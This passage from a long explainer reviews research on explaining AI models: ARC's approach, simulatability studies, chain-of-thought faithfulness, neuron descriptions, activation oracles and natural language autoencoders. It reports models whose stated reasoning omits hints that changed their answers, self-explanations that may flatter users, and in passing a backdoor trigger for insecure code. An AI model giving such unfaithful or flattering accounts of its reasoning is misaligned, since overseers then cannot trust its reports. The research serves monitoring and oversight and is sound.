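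ARC at first conceded part of the criticism. One of its researchers agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to AI safety could avoid the question of learned facts. ARC had also been willing to treat some consequences of logic as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, but by 2026 it had changed its position. It now says that everything in a purely computational system needs explaining, and that brute facts are acceptable only when they describe data from outside the system.

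For that data, ARC prefers the simplest facts from which it can derive the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, since stating it exactly means describing the model. ARC would therefore prefer to derive the niceness from simpler facts about the data and from the model's planning and memory, where deception should show up. The argument is plausible, but ARC hasn't tested it and says it isn't the main focus of its work.

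ARC also no longer thinks it has to decide which parts of a model deserve an explanation. It wants a single explanation, roughly as long as the list of weights, that helps answer typical questions about the model. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, and the estimator would use computing time to handle them. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question.

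These replies avoid some of Matolcsi's difficulties by making a bolder claim. An explaining algorithm no longer has to choose what matters, but it has to capture all of a model's learned structure, which ARC can't yet do for a network with 432 weights. The bolder claim also makes failure easier to recognise. If ARC can't explain a network that works entirely inside a closed environment, such as a Python interpreter, ARC can no longer attribute the failure to facts the network learned from the world.

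## Can people predict a model from the explanations they are given?

Nobody could read an explanation as long as a network's list of weights, though an algorithm might be able to use it. Most explanations of language models are much shorter, such as a few sentences, a list of important words or a diagram. One way to test such an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well a person or a second model can predict a system's outputs from an explanation of it.

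So far, explanations of language models have helped people predict the models only a little, but have made people much more confident. The explanations help other language models more, but often for reasons that have little to do with the model that gave the explanation.

### Tests on people

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old patient has heart disease, and the explanation gives the patient's age as the main reason. We might then expect a different prediction for a 40-year-old with the same symptoms.

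Such a test can easily overstate how much explanations help. An explanation can give away the output, so Hase and Bansal explained one set of examples and tested people on another. People also learn from the examples, so the researchers first measured how well people predicted the model after seeing the same examples without explanations. People can often guess a model's output by working out the right answer, so the researchers balanced the test between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong.

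The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made more than 2,100 predictions about two kinds of small network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation. One of them, LIME, runs a model on many altered versions of an input and lists the features that seem to affect the output most. It raised participants' accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. Showing people the most similar case the model had stored raised their accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from 63 per cent.

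The other eighteen comparisons showed no statistically significant gain. Out of twenty comparisons, about one should pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so the two successes are weak evidence. The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict how much an explanation would help them in the counterfactual test.

Language models can write their own explanations, which people might hope to find easier to use. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that would mislead a reader. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork isn't commonly eaten there. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it was, GPT-4 said no.

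Chen and colleagues collected follow-up questions that people felt able to answer from a model's explanation. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's answers matched people's inferences 81 to 84 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't measure how well people would have done without the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. People's judgments of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with how well it predicted GPT-4's answers. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make them more useful for predicting its answers.

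Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain of around 15 correct guesses in 700, which could easily be luck. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

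The volunteers' notes suggest why the explanations sometimes helped. They did best when GPT-4 had stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that GPT-4 hadn't mentioned, they had to guess. A persuasive detail could also turn a correct guess into a wrong one. Hong and Roth give the example of a volunteer who noticed that GPT-4 had compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign that it would call police work dangerous.

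### When a language model does the predicting

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may explain themselves better. To test many models cheaply, researchers now usually ask other language models to make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models this way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of questions about similar cases, such as two employees who might leave their company. Each model answered the first question in a pair and explained its answer. A panel of five language models then predicted the model's answer to the second question, with and without seeing the explanation.

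Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, they remove a third of the errors, so the normalised gain is 33 per cent. Depending on the model, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and removed 11 to 37 per cent of the errors. A perfect score wasn't possible, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, always predicting its most likely answer would have removed 78 per cent of the errors, while its explanations removed 36 per cent.

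This is the best evidence that current models' explanations carry information about their behaviour, but much of that information isn't specific to the model being explained. Mayne and colleagues also gave the panel explanations written by a model from a different family, which had reached the same answer but had no access to the first model's workings. Those explanations removed 28 to 33 per cent of the errors, about nine-tenths of the 30 to 36 per cent removed by the model's own. The advantage of a model's own explanations was small but appeared in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of self-knowledge.

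*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a second study by the same Vienna researchers, found something similar. Hong and Roth gave three small language models questions about a passage of text, and asked GPT-5-mini to predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation given to GPT-5-mini | Gain in percentage points |
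|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most affected the answer | 10 to 17 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| The word that most affected the answer | about 0 |

One model's reasoning also helped to predict the others. Reasoning by Llama, a model from Meta, raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18 points for the other two. In one example that Hong and Roth print, the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention a certain office, and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. Such reasoning nearly reveals the answer. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, in their first study, found a clear advantage for reasoning written before the answer, so the large gain may depend on this kind of task.

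Language models can also do well in these tests without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of classifiers that, for example, worked out people's professions from short biographies. The classifiers got half of the test cases wrong, so a model that always gave the right answer would have scored 50 per cent. Given the task and a list of possible answers, but no explanations or examples, models scored above 70 per cent on several tasks, so they must have matched at least two in five of the classifiers' mistakes.

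Adding explanations changed these predictions only slightly. One method associated the classifier's "dentist" category with "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and another with "Dentistry, teeth", but both led to the same average score in that test. Explanations helped more when the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

Hiding the names of the categories, so that "dentist" becomes "Class 1", is meant to force the predicting model to use the explanation. But Poché and colleagues found that when the names were hidden, an "explanation" that only revealed them, and contained nothing about how the classifier worked, beat every real explanation method.

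Language models are doubtful stand-ins for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 paper, trains a copy of the model to make the predictions. It relies on earlier evidence that scores from language models' predictions agree with people's judgements of which explanations are useful. But in Hong and Roth's first study, a language model's guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two language models tested by about 15 and 30 points, compared with 2 for the volunteers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the language models could decline to guess.

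These tests also don't measure whether an explanation saves computation. In some of Mayne and colleagues' trials, a model with 32 billion weights predicted the answers of one with 0.6 billion. Each token the larger model read or wrote took about fifty times as many operations as the smaller model would have used. Using an outside predictor saves computation only if the predictor is a person or a model much smaller than the one it predicts.

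### How far can we trust a model's account of itself?

A common way to check a model's stated reasoning is to add something to the prompt that could change its answer, then see whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Someone who read only the stated reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint caused the answer.

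Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests are becoming less useful because hints sway newer models less easily. They note that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it acknowledged having no workable test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Their own method doesn't depend on the model being misled, so it may remain useful as models improve.

The study also finds that some explanations are worse than none. Between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations misled the whole panel of predictors, with the smallest models doing worst. Explanations removed only 6 per cent of prediction errors on moral dilemmas, compared with 43 per cent on diabetes diagnoses. In one dilemma, a driverless car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women,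 it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 also contradicted itself on this dilemma.

Other researchers are more sceptical. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, and concluded that people can't generally trust these explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from introspection and may reflect a tendency to please the user. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the explanation may describe behaviour that the request itself changed.

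These positions are compatible. An explanation can improve predictions on average even if it doesn't describe the process that produced the answer, just as a falling barometer helps to predict a storm. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how a model will usually treat similar patients, but not for a guarantee, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only situations in which the models had no obvious reason to mislead.

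### Explanations that start from a run

A model has to produce an answer before it can explain it, so even its own explanations require running it first. People can then use those explanations to predict its answers to similar questions without running it again. Most methods for examining a language model's internals also require running it first, and they usually provide less information about how it will respond to new inputs.

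An early exception, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to write a single description of each neuron in GPT-2, meant to apply to any text. The researchers showed GPT-4 pieces of text along with a neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a description such as "fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the researchers scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

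The team described all 307,200 neurons, but the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. The Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that the average score in one layer was 0.147, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, the average in that layer rose to 0.718. But even a description with a perfect score would predict only one neuron's activation, not what the model writes. And GPT-4 is much larger than GPT-2, so predicting a single neuron this way takes more computation than running all of GPT-2.

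An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one particular output. Researchers run the model on a prompt, approximate its inner workings with parts that are easier to interpret, and draw the strongest connections between those parts. In a 2025 example, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. This suggested that replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California would change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

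That prediction succeeded, but it concerned an intervention on the same prompt, and checking it took another run. A graph for one prompt doesn't establish that the model uses the same two steps for other cities. Activation patching, which swaps activations between runs, also takes another forward pass for every swap, and a perfect fit may not hold for new names, as we saw with Juana and Kristi.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, they trained a model to give people clues to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word from that model's activations. This is more useful to an outsider than an explanation of a single output, because anyone who knows the secret word can predict something about every later conversation.

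But it is hard to tell whether an oracle's answers reveal anything about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle may just reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. Someone who already has the text could do the same without any activations.

Natural language autoencoders are designed to produce descriptions that capture what is in a model's activations. They consist of two adapted copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that Kit Fraser-Taliente and others applied the method to three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions were readable and informative, but some contained false claims about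 the text the model had been given, and further training didn't make these errors less frequent.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a reason. The researchers made one claim in each description false, then tested whether a model could still match the description to the right activation out of 40. It succeeded 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for the original descriptions. A description can therefore be wrong about an important detail and still identify an activation almost as reliably, so training that rewards only a close match will do little to discourage such mistakes.

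Better versions may reduce the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used activations from several layers and positions and made other changes that reduced the number of false claims. They tested whether the descriptions could reveal things such as a model making something up without saying so. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse again if training went on too long.

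The methods differ in what someone has to run first and in what they can then predict:

| Explanation | What someone has to run first | What it helps to predict about new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron description | The model, on a large body of text | One neuron's activation |
| Model's own explanation | The model, on one question | Its answers to similar questions |
| Attribution graph | The model, on one prompt | Possibly the steps it takes on related prompts |
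| Activation patching | The model, many times with parts altered | Possibly which parts matter on related prompts |
| Description of an activation | The model on one prompt, then a second model | Little, unless it reveals a lasting goal or secret |

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the activation a natural language autoencoder describes must come from the model's processing of the original input. By the time anyone has the description, they could have let the model finish its answer.

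### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

An experiment with chess players suggests that people can sometimes learn to predict a network much better. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that human players might not know.

The researchers compared AlphaZero's activations for lines of play it preferred with those for lines it rejected, and searched for directions that separated the two, treating each as a possible concept. They discarded concepts that seemed too close to what human games already contained. They also discarded those that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, since a person probably couldn't learn them either.

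Four of the world's top grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the new positions than they had on the original ones.

This was effectively a forward simulation test, and the players passed it without running AlphaZero on the new positions. But four players are too few to show how much of their improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers had also selected concepts that looked teachable, so the result doesn't show that people could learn most of what the network has learned.

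The grandmasters worked out the idea from good examples and years of training, not from a written rule, so part of what they learned was a skill. A player can learn to choose the right kind of move without being able to say why it works, much as the gunners in Galileo's dialogue knew the best angle for a cannon. That skill may be enough to predict AlphaZero.

### Must a person be able to follow the explanation?

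Most interpretability researchers assume that an explanation has to make sense to people. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Anthropic's researchers used almost the same words when they launched their Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for work on turning language models into "human-understandable computer programs". ARC, by contrast, would accept an explanation as long and unreadable as the network itself if an algorithm could use it to calculate what we want to know.

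People can use a readable explanation to answer questions its author hadn't thought of. For instance, the pairing argument works for other series of numbers, and someone who reads that a hospital's model relies on a blood test will see the danger in changing the units. Someone using an algorithm that calculates one average wouldn't learn of this danger unless they had asked about the units.

Requiring explanations to be readable also keeps the term from covering too much. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it does, but that people can predict hardly anything by looking at them. If an explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, it isn't obvious why the weights wouldn't count as one.

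ARC can answer that objection with its matching sampling principle, because a mechanistic estimate made from the weights alone usually can't match sampling. ARC has therefore replaced the requirement that people understand an explanation with one about accuracy and computation.

The simulatability studies give ARC some support, because neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their confidence showed how much it had helped them. Researchers who keep only the explanations that satisfy them may be selecting for persuasiveness.

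Reading the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons at one minute each would take one person 640 eight-hour days, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. People therefore need summaries, but a summary short enough to read may leave out the part on which a rare failure depends.

As a compromise, we could have language models read the explanations for us. Barez and colleagues include automated interpretability among the main research directions, but also discuss the guardrails it would need. Poché and colleagues' results give one reason for caution, because they show that a language model can appear to use an explanation while relying on prior knowledge. We would also have to understand the language model instead of the original network, and it might be just as opaque.

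ARC's estimator would be a fixed procedure, so people could study it once and use it for many networks. They wouldn't need to understand each network, but they would still need to understand why the estimator works, especially for events too rare to check by sampling. Mathematicians similarly understand why checking the cases is enough to prove the four-colour theorem.

That seems acceptable when someone has already specified the question. But a person who could read even part of a model's mechanism might notice a hidden condition that nobody had thought to ask about, such as the 2024 trigger for insecure code.
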